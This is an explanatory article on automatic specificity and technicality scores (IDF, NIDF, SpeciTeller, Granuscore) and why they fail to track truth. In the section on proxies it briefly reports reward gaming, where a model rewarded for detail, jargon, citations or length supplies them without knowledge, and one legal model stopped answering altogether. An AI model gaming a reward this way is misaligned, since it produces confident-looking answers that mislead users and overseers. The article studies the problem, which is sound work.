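# Specificity and technicality as automatic quality measures for generated text

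## What specificity and technicality scores measure

A program computes specificity and technicality scores from a text. A specificity score estimates how much precise detail the text gives, and a technicality score estimates how much specialist vocabulary it uses. Researchers have applied such scores to news, reviews, software documentation and the output of large language models. Most of the scores are easy to obtain because they need neither an expert reader nor a reference answer, so they often stand in for the overall quality of an answer. However, a detailed answer with many specialist terms can still be false.

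An invented example keeps the relevant properties apart. Suppose someone asks why ice floats on water and receives four answers.

| Answer | Text | Specificity | Technicality | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | Water expands by about 9 percent when it freezes, so ice weighs less than the same volume of water. | High | Low | Yes |
| Technical and correct | Hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open hexagonal lattice, which lowers the density to 0.917 g/cm³. | High | High | Yes |
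| Technical and wrong | Hydrogen bonds pull the molecules into a compact cubic lattice, which raises the surface tension to 0.917 N/m. | High | High | No |
| Vague and full of jargon | Thermodynamic and intermolecular factors govern the phase behaviour of aqueous systems, with implications for buoyancy. | Low | High | No |

Specificity is the amount and precision of detail that a text conveys. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) defines it the same way. Three of the answers about ice are very specific, since each gives a mechanism and a figure. The vague answer has so little detail that a reader who had never seen ice could not tell from it whether ice floats or sinks.

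Technicality is the degree to which a text uses the specialist vocabulary of a field, and jargon is the part of that vocabulary an outsider would probably not understand. A text can use more jargon without giving more information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the plain version credits exercise with healthy blood pressure and body weight, and the rewritten version credits it with "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The rewritten version offers very little more to someone looking for health advice.

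A text is correct if its claims are true and answer the question. The vague answer contains nothing plainly false, but it fails because it explains nothing. The technical and wrong answer fails because ordinary ice has an open, hexagonal lattice and floats because of its low density, regardless of surface tension. This answer differs from the technical and correct one by only a few words, so counting numerals, long words or chemistry terms would give nearly the same result for both, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of physics.

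Granularity, which is easy to confuse with specificity, is how fine or coarse the things named in a text are. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic measure of granularity and uses the birthplace of the skateboarder Tony Hawk as an example. "San Diego", "California" and "the United States" are all true answers, each coarser than the one before. Ellinger and colleagues note that speakers who are unsure often choose a coarser answer because it still informs without overcommitting them. D'Antonio and colleagues show how granularity differs from specificity. Replacing "software" with "nginx", a web server, makes a sentence both finer-grained and more specific, while adding when or why to restart nginx makes it more specific without changing its granularity. Technical vocabulary also has no fixed relation to granularity. For example, "aqueous systems" is more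 technical than "water" but coarser.

### Two senses of "specific"

Papers on generated text use the word "specific" in two senses, often without making clear which. In one sense, a specific text is rich in detail. Ko, Durrett and Li (2018), in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, quote a dictionary definition about "relating uniquely to a particular subject" but measure the level of detail in a single sentence, which their raters judged without surrounding context. For example, a remark that women spend an average of $4,000 on mascara in their lifetime is more specific than a remark that a brand is very popular.

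In the other sense, a reply is specific when it is tied to the conversation that came before it. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) use this sense in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* and explicitly set aside how concrete the reply's language is. They took the term from *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which gives the example of a user who loves the Eurovision song contest. The reply "Me too" scores 0 because it would fit many conversations, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1.

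That second reply contains hardly any detail. The mascara sentence is full of detail, but as a reply to the same Eurovision fan it would have nothing to do with what the fan said. A text can therefore be specific in either sense without the other, and a few researchers have measured the two separately. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) measures "specificity" by the rareness of a reply's words and "response-relatedness" by the reply's similarity to the partner's last remark. The paper's unmodified chatbot had trouble with both, giving dull replies such as "I like all kinds of music" and unrelated ones such as "Do you have any pets?"

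Most automatic scores that take little compute measure detail, while the best-known human labels for specificity in chatbots measure fit to the conversation. A finding that people value replies that fit the conversation is therefore weak support for a score that counts rare words.

### The problem of generic replies

Specificity became a goal in chatbot research because early neural chatbots gave answers that would suit almost any message. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a chatbot on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. Its top-ranked reply to questions about its age, its name and what it was doing was "I don't know". Better replies were far down the list. For the question about age, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of -0.79 and "Twenty-five" had -1.64 (closer to zero means more probable).

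Li and colleagues traced generic replies at least partly to the training objective, which favours the most probable reply to a given message. "I don't know" is a possible reply to nearly everything, and it appeared in 0.45 percent of the sentences in their subtitle data. Any particular reply with more content is rare, so a system that selects the most probable reply will keep choosing generic ones.

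Their remedy was to penalise a reply for being probable regardless of the message. With $S$ for the message and $T$ for the reply, the system picks the $T$ that maximises

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. "I don't know" has a high $p(T)$, so it loses ground to replies that are probable only after this particular message. This is specificity as fit to the conversation.

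A year later, in *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2016) found the approach effective but objected that it needed a second model, which doubled the computation. In a chatbot for software helpdesks, they instead rewarded rare words, using inverse document frequency (IDF), a standard measure of how few texts in a collection contain a word. This was much simpler, but it also changed what the reward measured, because the average rarity of a reply's words doesn't depend on what the user asked.

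### How people labelled Meena and LaMDA

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google went back to human judgment to evaluate Meena, the chatbot they presented in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. They were told to mark a reply as not making sense if it seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, and such a reply also counted as not specific. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, while a reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer makes sense and is specific.

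Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot to show why they needed the second question, about specificity. It replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Workers judged 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot that could hold some kind of conversation. GenericBot scored higher because a reply with no content gives a rater nothing to object to. On specificity, GenericBot scored 0 percent and DialoGPT 39 percent, so averaging the two scores put DialoGPT ahead, at 51 percent to 35 percent.

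The specificity labels were less reliable than the sensibleness labels, with workers agreeing on 66 percent of specificity judgments and 76 percent of sensibleness judgments. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance so that 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.30 for specificity and 0.42 for sensibleness. Adiwardana and colleagues called the average of the two scores a proxy for human likeness, but people's own conversation scored markedly lower on specificity than on sensibleness, so the most specific reply possible is not obviously the most humanlike. The instructions addressed truth only through the words "factually wrong", and they told workers to rely on common sense, which will catch an absurd claim more readily than a plausible false one.

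Thoppilan and colleagues kept the sensibleness and specificity labels for LaMDA, a later Google chatbot, but found that they were no longer enough. For example, a chatbot asked how to throw a ball could reply that you first pick it up and then throw it. This reply makes sense and is specific to the question, but it doesn't help. So they added a label for interestingness. They also added a separate measure, groundedness, because language models of the time tended to produce plausible but incorrect statements, which could still earn full marks on the other three labels. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the percentage that authoritative sources support.

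They also used the quality labels, originally a way for people to grade a chatbot, to train a classifier that ranked LaMDA's candidate replies to choose which one the user saw.

### Proxies and their limits

Scores that need no human rater at the moment of use come in four broad families:

- Word-rarity scores, such as those of Yao and colleagues and See and colleagues, go by how uncommon the words are.
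- Trained predictors, such as the one that Ko and colleagues built, learn from sentences that people have already labelled as general or specific.
- Vocabulary lists serve mostly for technicality. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) takes as jargon the percentage of words that do not appear on a list of 3,000 familiar English words.
- LLM ratings come from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate answers or choose between them. In *SCORE* (2026), several such evaluators check whether each claim in an answer about natural hazards gives the type of hazard, the place, the time and the intensity. They also check these details against retrieved documents, so this "specificity" already includes some verification.

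The usual test of a score is rank correlation, which compares how the score and human ratings order a set of texts. It is 1 when the orders match, around 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. Sentence length alone sets a high baseline, since Ellinger and colleagues report that word count has a rank correlation of 0.67 with human specificity ratings for news and 0.45 for tweets. Even a much higher correlation would only show that a score tracks what readers perceive as detail, and it would give no information about accuracy if the raters didn't check the facts.

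All of these scores are proxies when people use them to judge quality, and they are tempting because they are easier to measure than quality itself. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, split text quality into separate dimensions and looked for an automatic measure of each. A readability formula could measure word complexity, but they had to rely on human annotators for factuality, which matters more to readers.

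A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a reward model is only a proxy for human preference and that a high score from one is not enough. Reward models and LLM judges can come to favour detail or terminology even if nobody has written a specificity formula. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists specificity and technicality as separate attributes of answers and finds that LLM judges tend to prefer more of each; either attribute alone predicts their preferences with about 64 percent accuracy. By contrast, in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which covers material as different as mathematics answers, peer review and creative writing, an item's share of jargon did not predict its preference label in any task; results ranged from 0.40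 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The two works used different data and methods, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to assume that a judge's preference for technical language reflects something readers want.

Specificity and technicality scores become even less reliable as measures of quality when a model is trained to maximize them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it measured. In ordinary writing, detail and terminology carry some information about quality because a writer who knows a subject can give details and knows the terms for them. But a model rewarded directly for detail and terminology can supply them without that knowledge. The wrong answer about ice would receive the same reward as the equally technical correct one.

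A reply can be specific to its conversation and still be unfaithful to its source document. Chawla and colleagues scored replies on both qualities and found a trivial way to raise either score at the expense of the other. Hiding parts of the document from the model improved the fit to the conversation but hurt faithfulness, and hiding parts of the conversation did the reverse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal terms and length when it answered yes-or-no legal questions. Its accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mostly because it stopped giving an answer.

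## Computing specificity from word rarity

The simplest specificity scores count how many texts in a collection contain each word. The method comes from library search, where Karen Spärck Jones's *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (1972) redefined specificity. Until then, an index term's specificity depended on its meaning, so "cocoa" was more specific than "beverage" because it represented a concept in more detail.

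Spärck Jones argued that a search system should judge a term's specificity by its use rather than its meaning. A term that many documents share does little to separate the few a reader wants from the rest, however precise its meaning. In one of her test collections, which held 797 documents on information science, the stem "index-" occurred in 199, so it worked as a vague term despite its fairly definite meaning. She therefore measured specificity by the number of documents a term applies to, with fewer documents meaning a more specific term.

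She first tried deleting the most common terms from readers' requests. In the information science collection, this cut the share of relevant documents that a search could reach from 75 to 25 percent, because people phrase their requests largely in common words. So she kept every term and gave the rarer ones more weight. A term's weight rose by one each time the number of documents containing it roughly halved. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 of them had a weight of 2, and a term found in three had a weight of 7. A document's score was the total weight of the request terms it contained. This weighting substantially improved the results on all three collections she tested.

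Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, gives the form that people now usually cite. If a collection has $N$ documents and $n_t$ of them contain the term $t$, then

$$\text{IDF}(t) = \log \frac{N}{n_t}.$$

Spärck Jones's weights were a whole-number approximation to this, with logarithms to base 2. The base doesn't affect a ranking, since changing it multiplies every weight by the same constant. The fraction $n_t/N$ estimates the probability that a random document contains the term. If terms occurred independently, the probability of finding several in one document would be the product of their separate probabilities. The justification for using logarithms is that they turn this product into a sum.

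In search, however, the sum covers only the words of the request. The request connects the weights to what the reader wants, and the probabilistic theory that Robertson favours gives every other word a weight of zero. In 1974 Robertson proposed reading IDF as a measure of how much information a word carries. He later found this reading problematic, partly because every word in a document would then carry information whether or not the request contained it. A specificity score for generated text has this feature, since it averages over all the words of a reply and leaves out the request.

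### How chatbot researchers used IDF and NIDF

For their helpdesk chatbot, Yao and colleagues counted sentences instead of documents. They scored a sentence $c$ of $|c|$ words by its average IDF:

$$\text{IDF}(c) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{w \in c} \text{IDF}(w).$$

They used this average to choose among candidate replies, to reward the model during training and to evaluate the results. The unmodified model's replies averaged 2.35, compared with 2.74 for the training data, which came from human agents and customers. Using the score to help choose among candidates raised the average to 2.83. Using it as a training reward raised the average only to 2.40, though some replies became noticeably more useful. In one conversation, the unmodified model generated "okay, thank you for that information", while the model trained with the reward generated instructions to click a link and report back on reaching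 a page for entering a six-digit code.

Yao and colleagues also found that a higher average IDF doesn't always mean replies are closer to what a person wrote. When the unmodified model drew its words at random according to their probabilities, its average IDF rose to 2.76, almost exactly the human level. But its BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the replies share with the human agent's, fell from 11.42 to 7.02.

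See and colleagues rescaled IDF in 2019 so that every word would score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NIDF}(w) = \frac{\text{IDF}(w) - \text{IDF}_{\min}}{\text{IDF}_{\max} - \text{IDF}_{\min}}.$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the whole vocabulary, so the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1. See and colleagues added NIDF to the chatbot's scoring of each possible next word, which at high settings produced nonsensical strings of rare words. They also computed the mean NIDF of each reply in the training data and used it to sort the replies into ten equal-sized groups, so that the chatbot could learn to write at a requested level.

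Mean NIDF varies little relative to its 0-to-1 scale because common words make up most of any sentence. Human replies averaged 0.21 and the basic chatbot's 0.17. The score is also a poor measure of whether a reply fits the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, the user mentions studying law. The reply "So you are a law student?" has an NIDF of 0.183, while "That sounds like a lot of fun", which would suit many other messages, has 0.184.

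*Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) used mean NIDF as one of seven attributes in a weighted combination that filtered poor examples out of chatbot training data. Mean NIDF was meant to catch generic replies such as "That's great". Separate attributes covered repetition, relatedness to the context and contradiction of it.

### A worked example

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 chatbot replies. All the counts here are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

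| Word | Replies containing it | IDF | NIDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 0.69 | 0 |
| blood | 5,000 | 3.00 | 0.21 |
| hypertension | 200 | 6.21 | 0.51 |
| hypotension | 200 | 6.21 | 0.51 |
| hypertenshun | 1 | 11.51 | 1 |

The IDF of "blood" is ln(100,000 / 5,000), or 3.00. Subtracting the minimum of 0.69 and dividing by the range, 10.82, gives an NIDF of 0.21.

Scoring whole sentences requires NIDFs for a few more words. If "is" occurs in 40,000 replies, "not" in 10,000, "high" in 4,000 and "pressure" in 2,000, their NIDFs are 0.02, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.30.

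| Sentence | Mean NIDF | Highest NIDF | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension is high blood pressure. | 0.25 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Hypotension is high blood pressure. | 0.25 | 0.51 | No |
| Hypertension is not high blood pressure. | 0.24 | 0.51 | No |
| Hypertenshun is high blood pressure. | 0.35 | 1 | Yes, but misspelt |

Hypotension is low blood pressure, so swapping the two terms makes a correct definition wrong, but the score doesn't change. Adding "not" also makes the sentence false, but moves the mean by less than 0.02. The spelling mistake causes the largest change, making the sentence look far more specific than the correct version.

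### Why an average over words cannot see truth

The example doesn't depend on unlucky counts. Take any score that gives each word a fixed value $f(w)$ and averages the values over the $m$ words of a text:

$$S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(w_i).$$

The score depends only on which words occur and how often, not on their order, so "smoking causes cancer" and "cancer causes smoking" receive the same score whatever values $f$ assigns.

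Replacing one word $w$ with another word $w'$ changes the score by $(f(w') - f(w))/m$, which is zero if the two are equally rare. Swapping opposites, rival drugs or neighbouring years produces a plausible error, but these words are often about equally common, so the score often barely changes. Even if one word is somewhat rarer, the change in score shrinks as the answer gets longer.

Inserting a word $v$ changes the score by $(f(v) - S)/(m+1)$. With the invented counts, adding "not" to a twenty-word reply with a score of 0.25 lowers it by about 0.005. An extra adjective could easily change the score more.

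A bigger collection or a better formula for rarity would not help, since either would only change the values of $f$. Taking the sum or the highest value instead of the average would not help either, because both still ignore word order. Even if such a score correlated with accuracy across many answers, it would not catch a mistake in a particular answer.

### Choices that change the score

The formulas for these scores leave several decisions open, and the choice of reference collection probably matters most. If the 100,000 replies came from a heart clinic and 20,000 of them contained "hypertension", the word's NIDF would fall from 0.51 to 0.08, assuming the same minimum and maximum. This is the "index-" effect that Spärck Jones observed. Nearly any medical answer will look specific when scored against a general collection, while a medical collection will highlight the terms that are unusual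 even for doctors.

NIDF also depends on the size of the collection. Suppose the collection grew to a million replies and every word still appeared in the same share of them, except the misspelling, which still occurred once. The IDF of "hypertension" would not change, but its NIDF would drop to 0.42, because the rarest word sets the top of the scale and that word's IDF would rise. NIDFs from different collections are therefore not comparable, even for the same sentence.

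Words that never occur in the collection are a further problem, since the plain formula divides by zero. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, used a smoothed version that simplifies to

$$\log \frac{N + 1}{n + 0.5}.$$

Smoothing gives unseen words a finite value, which prevents a program from crashing. But these words, including unseen misspellings, still get the highest possible value.

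Huang and colleagues compared human-written texts with LLM-written ones, most of which were rewrites of the human texts by a small Llama 3 model. They computed IDF from the human texts only, which kept words the models used heavily from looking common. The LLM texts had a higher average IDF than the human texts among the 2,000 most common words, but a lower one among rarer words. The models replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", but used specialist words such as "catalyzes" less often. A single average over all words mixes these opposite tendencies. A manual check of 200 pairs per collection found that the rewrites kept the original meaning, as intended, so a more formal style explains the higher IDF among common words better than added detail does.

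Scoring a whole reply requires combining the rarities of its words. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Control the Specificity in Neural Response Generation*, trained a chatbot on 3.8 million exchanges from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that scoring a reply by its rarest word worked better than averaging the rarity of all its words. They reasoned that a reply needs only some specific words to be specific. This is reasonable, since "is" and "the" shouldn't lower the score of a sentence that names a disease. However, the score then depends on one word, so the misspelling in the invented example would earn the reply a 1, the highest possible score. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 40,000 most common words in the chatbot's reply vocabulary and replaced the others with a placeholder. Applying such a limit before scoring would remove most one-off spelling mistakes,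 along with some technical terms.

A gentler method caps the rarity score. *Lightweight Decoding Strategies for Increasing Specificity* (2021) divides the count of the most common word by 100 times the count of the word being scored, and caps the result at 1. With the invented counts, "blood" would get 0.1, and "hypertension" and its misspelling would both get 1. The misspelling no longer scores higher than the real word, but the score can't distinguish between degrees of rarity once it reaches 1.

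Many programs delete stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is") before averaging, which makes the score depend less on how a sentence is built. But standard stop lists often include "not". Without "is" and "not", the true and negated definitions of hypertension both score 0.31, so the small difference that the negation made to the score disappears. Spärck Jones's failed attempts to delete common terms are only a loose parallel, because she needed those terms to find documents rather than to describe them.

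Numbers and names need special handling. Most exact figures are rare, so "0.917" and "0.719" will both score near the maximum in a collection of everyday conversation. Replacing all numerals with one placeholder avoids this, but the placeholder will be common, so exact figures will then score as vague. Another approach is to count such items directly. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) has an LLM count the expressions in seven categories, including people, places, organisations and percentages, and divide by the total number of words. A percentage then counts the same however rare its digits are. The instructions also forbid the LLM from using outside knowledge, so an incorrect percentage counts as much as a correct one.

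Finally, each way of combining words treats length differently. The one-word reply "Hypertension" has a mean NIDF of 0.51, twice that of the full definition, although it tells the reader less. A sum instead favors longer texts because it rises with nearly every added word, and the highest value can never fall as a text gets longer. Dividing by length also discards useful information, since word count alone tracks human ratings of specificity fairly well in news text. For long documents, an average may barely move; D'Antonio and colleagues mention a study of technical documentation that found small changes in average TF-IDF (IDF multiplied by a word's count in the document) hard to interpret. Reporting length next to any of these scores is sensible, as is comparing texts of similar length where possible.

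### Rarity in context

A later variant replaces the fixed count with a language model's prediction. Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, used BERT, a model that Google had trained to fill in missing words, and trained it further on everyday conversations. They hid each word of a reply in turn and recorded the probability that BERT gave to the hidden word. For a reply with words $w_1, \ldots, w_m$, the score is the negative log-likelihood

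$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(w_i \mid \text{the other words of the reply}),$$

so it is high when the words are hard to guess from their neighbours. Phy and colleagues deliberately left out the message that the reply answered, which makes this a measure of detail and not of fit to the conversation.

To test the score, they collected five replies to each of 50 messages and asked four volunteers whether each reply had at least some detail. The score's rank correlation with these ratings was 0.50, and its Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.42. These correlations are moderate, but the human raters averaged only 0.52 on the same comparison, and the best of them reached 0.64. With 250 replies and a yes-or-no question, the result shows little more than that the score tracks something people recognise as detail in casual conversation.

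Phy and colleagues suggested that the correlation was only moderate because the method assumes that a reply is specific if it contains at least one uncommon word. They also noticed that the method tended to give high scores to repetitive replies, such as one about getting "a new place to be a good place to get a new place", which has no rare words or useful detail.

Unlike an average of IDFs, this score can respond to word order and to "not", because both affect BERT's predictions. But it gives higher scores to less predictable text, which could easily count against true sentences. If "hypertension" often appeared near "high blood pressure" in the model's training text, "hypertension is low blood pressure" would be harder to predict than the true statement and would score as more specific. A popular misconception, however, would be easy to predict and would score low.

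## Predicting specificity with trained models

Word rarity, numerals, names and sentence length are all signs of detail, and a trained predictor learns from labelled sentences how much weight to give each one. Few people have rated sentences for specificity, so these labels are scarce. Researchers have found several substitutes, and the choice of substitute affects what the resulting score means.

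### SpeciTeller

Li and Nenkova (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity*, presented SpeciTeller, which scores an English sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (detailed). The University of Pennsylvania's page for the tool gives two examples about cheating on school tests. A sentence saying that evidence of cheating has surfaced in several states scores 0.05, and one about altered answers at 40 schools in California scores 0.90.

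The training sentences came from Wall Street Journal articles in which annotators had marked how neighbouring sentences relate. In one type of pair, the second sentence gives an instance of what the first describes. In one such pair, the first sentence says that a man spent $300 million on his art business this year, and the second says that his gallery spent $23 million at one Sotheby's auction. Following earlier work, Li and Nenkova labelled each first sentence general and each second sentence specific. This gave them 2,796 examples without anyone having to rate specificity, but the labels are rough. For example, the first sentence about the art business is labelled general even though it contains an exact sum of money.

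They then described each sentence with two sets of features. The surface features include the number of words, numerals, capital letters and symbols, the average word length, and the lowest, average and highest IDF. They also include opinionated words and published ratings of how familiar a word is and how easily people can picture it. The second set represents words by the contexts they occur in, using 100 clusters of words with similar contexts and a list of 100 numbers for each word, averaged over the sentence. This lets the program treat a word that was not in its training data much like its near-synonyms. The surface features reached 74 percent accuracy and the word representations 72 percent, compared with 63 percent for using the words themselves as features and 55 percent for labelling every sentence specific.

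To improve on this, Li and Nenkova used co-training to learn from unlabelled text. They trained one classifier on the surface features and another on the word representations. One classifier labelled many news sentences, and the ones it was most confident about were added to the training set. The other classifier retrained on the larger set and then labelled more sentences. Because the two classifiers use different evidence, each can supply examples that the other finds difficult. The benefit levelled off after about 34,000 added sentences.

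The added sentences show that the classifiers had learned more than sentence length. The classifiers labelled the six-word sentence "Shipments fell 0.7 percent in September" as specific, and a 27-word sentence about the low profile of track and field in the United States as general. On 885 news sentences that people had labelled, the final system was 81.6 percent accurate, compared with 77.4 percent for an earlier system that needed a grammatical analysis of each sentence.

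SpeciTeller's score is the average of the two classifiers' probabilities that a sentence is specific. A score of 0.9 therefore means the classifiers are fairly sure the sentence is specific, not that it has twice as much detail as one scoring 0.45. The scores also cluster at the ends of the scale. When D'Antonio and colleagues scored 900,406 Wikipedia sentences, 41 percent fell in the top twentieth of the range, where differences between scores are too small to mean much.

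For a text of several sentences, Li and Nenkova weighted each sentence by its length:

$$\text{spec}(\text{text}) = \frac{\sum_s |s| \, p(s)}{\sum_s |s|},$$

where $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$ and $p(s)$ is its score. A 30-word sentence with a score of 0.9 and a 10-word sentence with a score of 0.1 give 0.7, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. The weighting keeps a brief "Yes, that's right" from dragging down a detailed answer, but it also adds to the influence of long sentences, which already tend to score higher.

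A predictor trained on newspapers may also misjudge other kinds of text. Lugini and Litman (2017), in *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion*, tested SpeciTeller on 2,057 contributions by high school students to discussions of books. They measured agreement with human labels by weighted kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. SpeciTeller reached only 0.50, even with cut-offs chosen to suit the test data. Retraining a classifier on classroom talk with the same features raised kappa to 0.58, and adding more features and a small neural network raised it to 0.66.

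Some features may even have the opposite effect in a new setting. In the news data, familiar words and easily pictured words were more common in general sentences, but both properties counted towards specificity in one of Lugini and Litman's classroom models. A weight in a model with many features isn't quite the same as a raw difference, so this suggests a reversal but doesn't prove it. Technical documentation is also difficult to score. D'Antonio and colleagues found that SpeciTeller rated it less specific on average than Wikipedia.

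### Adapting to a new kind of text without labels

Ko and colleagues wanted a predictor trained on news that would also work on tweets or reviews without new labels. They also wanted it to score degrees of specificity, although their 4,300 news sentences were labelled only as general or specific.

Their predictor is a neural network that reads a sentence word by word and combines the result with SpeciTeller's surface features. Training uses two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher". The student learns from the labelled news sentences in the ordinary way. Both copies also receive sentences from news and from the new kind of text, with random damage that differs between the two. The damage includes deleting some words and replacing others with random values. A penalty then pushes the student's prediction towards the teacher's:

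$$L_{\text{agree}} = (\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score})^2.$$

Nobody needs to know the right score to compute this penalty, which is why unlabelled tweets are enough. It discourages the network from relying on details that a little damage would change. The teacher doesn't learn directly. After each step, its parameters $\theta$ move slightly towards the student's parameters $\phi$:

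$$\theta_t = 0.999\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\phi_t.$$

The teacher is a running average of past students, which makes it more stable than any one of them, and it produces the final scores.

The agreement penalty has an unwanted side effect, because the easiest way for two networks to agree is to give every sentence nearly the same score. Most predictions did end up between 0.4 and 0.6. Ko and colleagues countered this with a second penalty on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each batch of predictions:

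$$L_{\text{spread}} = |\sigma - 0.227| + |\mu - 0.417|.$$

The two constants come from news sentences that people had rated on a graded scale. Ratings of tweets, Yelp reviews and film reviews had similar means and spreads, so the assumption was reasonable for those texts. It would be less reasonable for a collection of unusually vague or detailed answers. D'Antonio and colleagues found that a later version of the code applies the penalty to the unlabelled texts themselves. This pulls every collection towards the same average, so averages from that version are a poor way to compare collections.

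Crowd workers rated between 845 and 984 texts of each kind for the test. The predictor's average error was about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.33 for SpeciTeller. Its rank correlations with the ratings were 0.68 for tweets, 0.75 for Yelp reviews and 0.70 for film reviews, but the same network without either penalty reached 0.62, 0.73 and 0.68. The adaptation improved the ordering only a little and mainly put the scores on a more realistic scale.

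Ko and colleagues also used the predictor to filter training data for a chatbot. They trained two chatbots on questions and answers from film subtitles. For one, they removed answers of fewer than five words, about half of the data. For the other, they removed the same number of answers, choosing those with the lowest predicted specificity. They adjusted both chatbots to give replies of the same average length, and seven crowd workers compared the replies to each of 388 questions.

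| Crowd workers' choice | More informative | Better quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filtered by specificity | 38.9% | 34.7% |
| Chatbot filtered by length | 29.0% | 28.9% |
| Tie | 32.1% | 36.4% |

This is better evidence than a correlation because the score improved a decision otherwise based on length. The gain is modest, though, and smaller for quality than for informativeness. The workers judged how useful the information was without checking it against any source, so the result is only weak evidence about accuracy.

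The predictor is difficult to reproduce. The trained network behind the 2019 results is not available, so D'Antonio and colleagues ran the later code on the original test data. The correlations fell to 0.47 for tweets, 0.61 for Yelp reviews and 0.26 for film reviews. They could not tell which difference between the versions caused the drop. Anyone who uses the public code will probably get correlations closer to these than to the published ones.

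### Granuscore

Ellinger and colleagues built Granuscore to measure granularity, so it scores the things that a sentence names and not the total amount of detail. The computation has five steps:

1. A language-processing program splits the sentence into the phrases that refer to something, keeping noun phrases such as "a rusty wrench" whole and dropping stop words.
2. A neural network turns each phrase into a point in a space shaped like a ball. Its training on WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English words, placed general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. The distance from the centre is the first clue to granularity.
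3. The program compares the point with those of 999 anchor entities, drawn at random from the database Wikidata and then kept fixed. This locates the phrase relative to many other things.
4. Boosted decision trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) combine the distance and the comparisons into a raw score. Ellinger and colleagues trained the trees on 6,702 questions whose answers an LLM had listed from fine to coarse.
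5. The program converts the raw score to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns.

A lower score means a more specific phrase. A sentence's score is the average over its phrases, and a longer text's score is the average over the 80 percent of its sentences with the lowest scores. A sentence with no usable phrase gets 100, the highest possible score.

| Sentence | Granuscore |
|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29.3 |
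| Tony Hawk was born in California. | 40.3 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 54.8 |
| A skateboarder was born in the United States. | 74.5 |
| A sportsman was born in the United States. | 81.6 |

The first three sentences make the place less specific, and the last two do the same for the person. All five are true, but a false version naming another Californian city would probably score about the same, as with the word-rarity scores. Ellinger and colleagues also found that language models' wrong answers were on average slightly more specific than their correct ones.

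The main test used pairs of answers from questions held out of training. Some pairs came from the same question, such as "San Diego" and "California". Others came from different questions, which are harder to order because the answers can be unrelated, such as "skateboarder" and "California". Granuscore ordered 83.8 percent of pairs correctly across all questions and 89.0 percent within single questions. Distance from the centre alone ordered 80.8 percent correctly across questions, so the anchors and trees added only three points. The number of anchors mattered little, and 33 gave 83.4 percent.

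A simpler approach is to look each phrase up in WordNet and count how many levels down the hierarchy it is. This ordered 58.1 percent of pairs correctly across questions, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. It could assign a depth to only 17.6 percent of the answers, because many answers to factual questions are names of people, towns and companies, and a dictionary cannot list them all.

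Word rarity is a good guide to specificity for places, but not for occupations, categories or parts. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used chains of facts in Wikidata to build pairs of answers that differ in specificity, such as "Ontario" and "Canada" as locations for Toronto. Human judges agreed with the intended order 97 percent of the time. Choosing the rarer word identified the more specific answer in 95 percent of location pairs and 86 percent of birthplace pairs, but in only 50 to 53 percent of pairs about occupations, categories and parts. "Singer" is more specific than "musician", and "mouth" is more specific than "head", but the more specific word may not be rarer. Rarity works for places largely because people write about countries more than about the towns in them.

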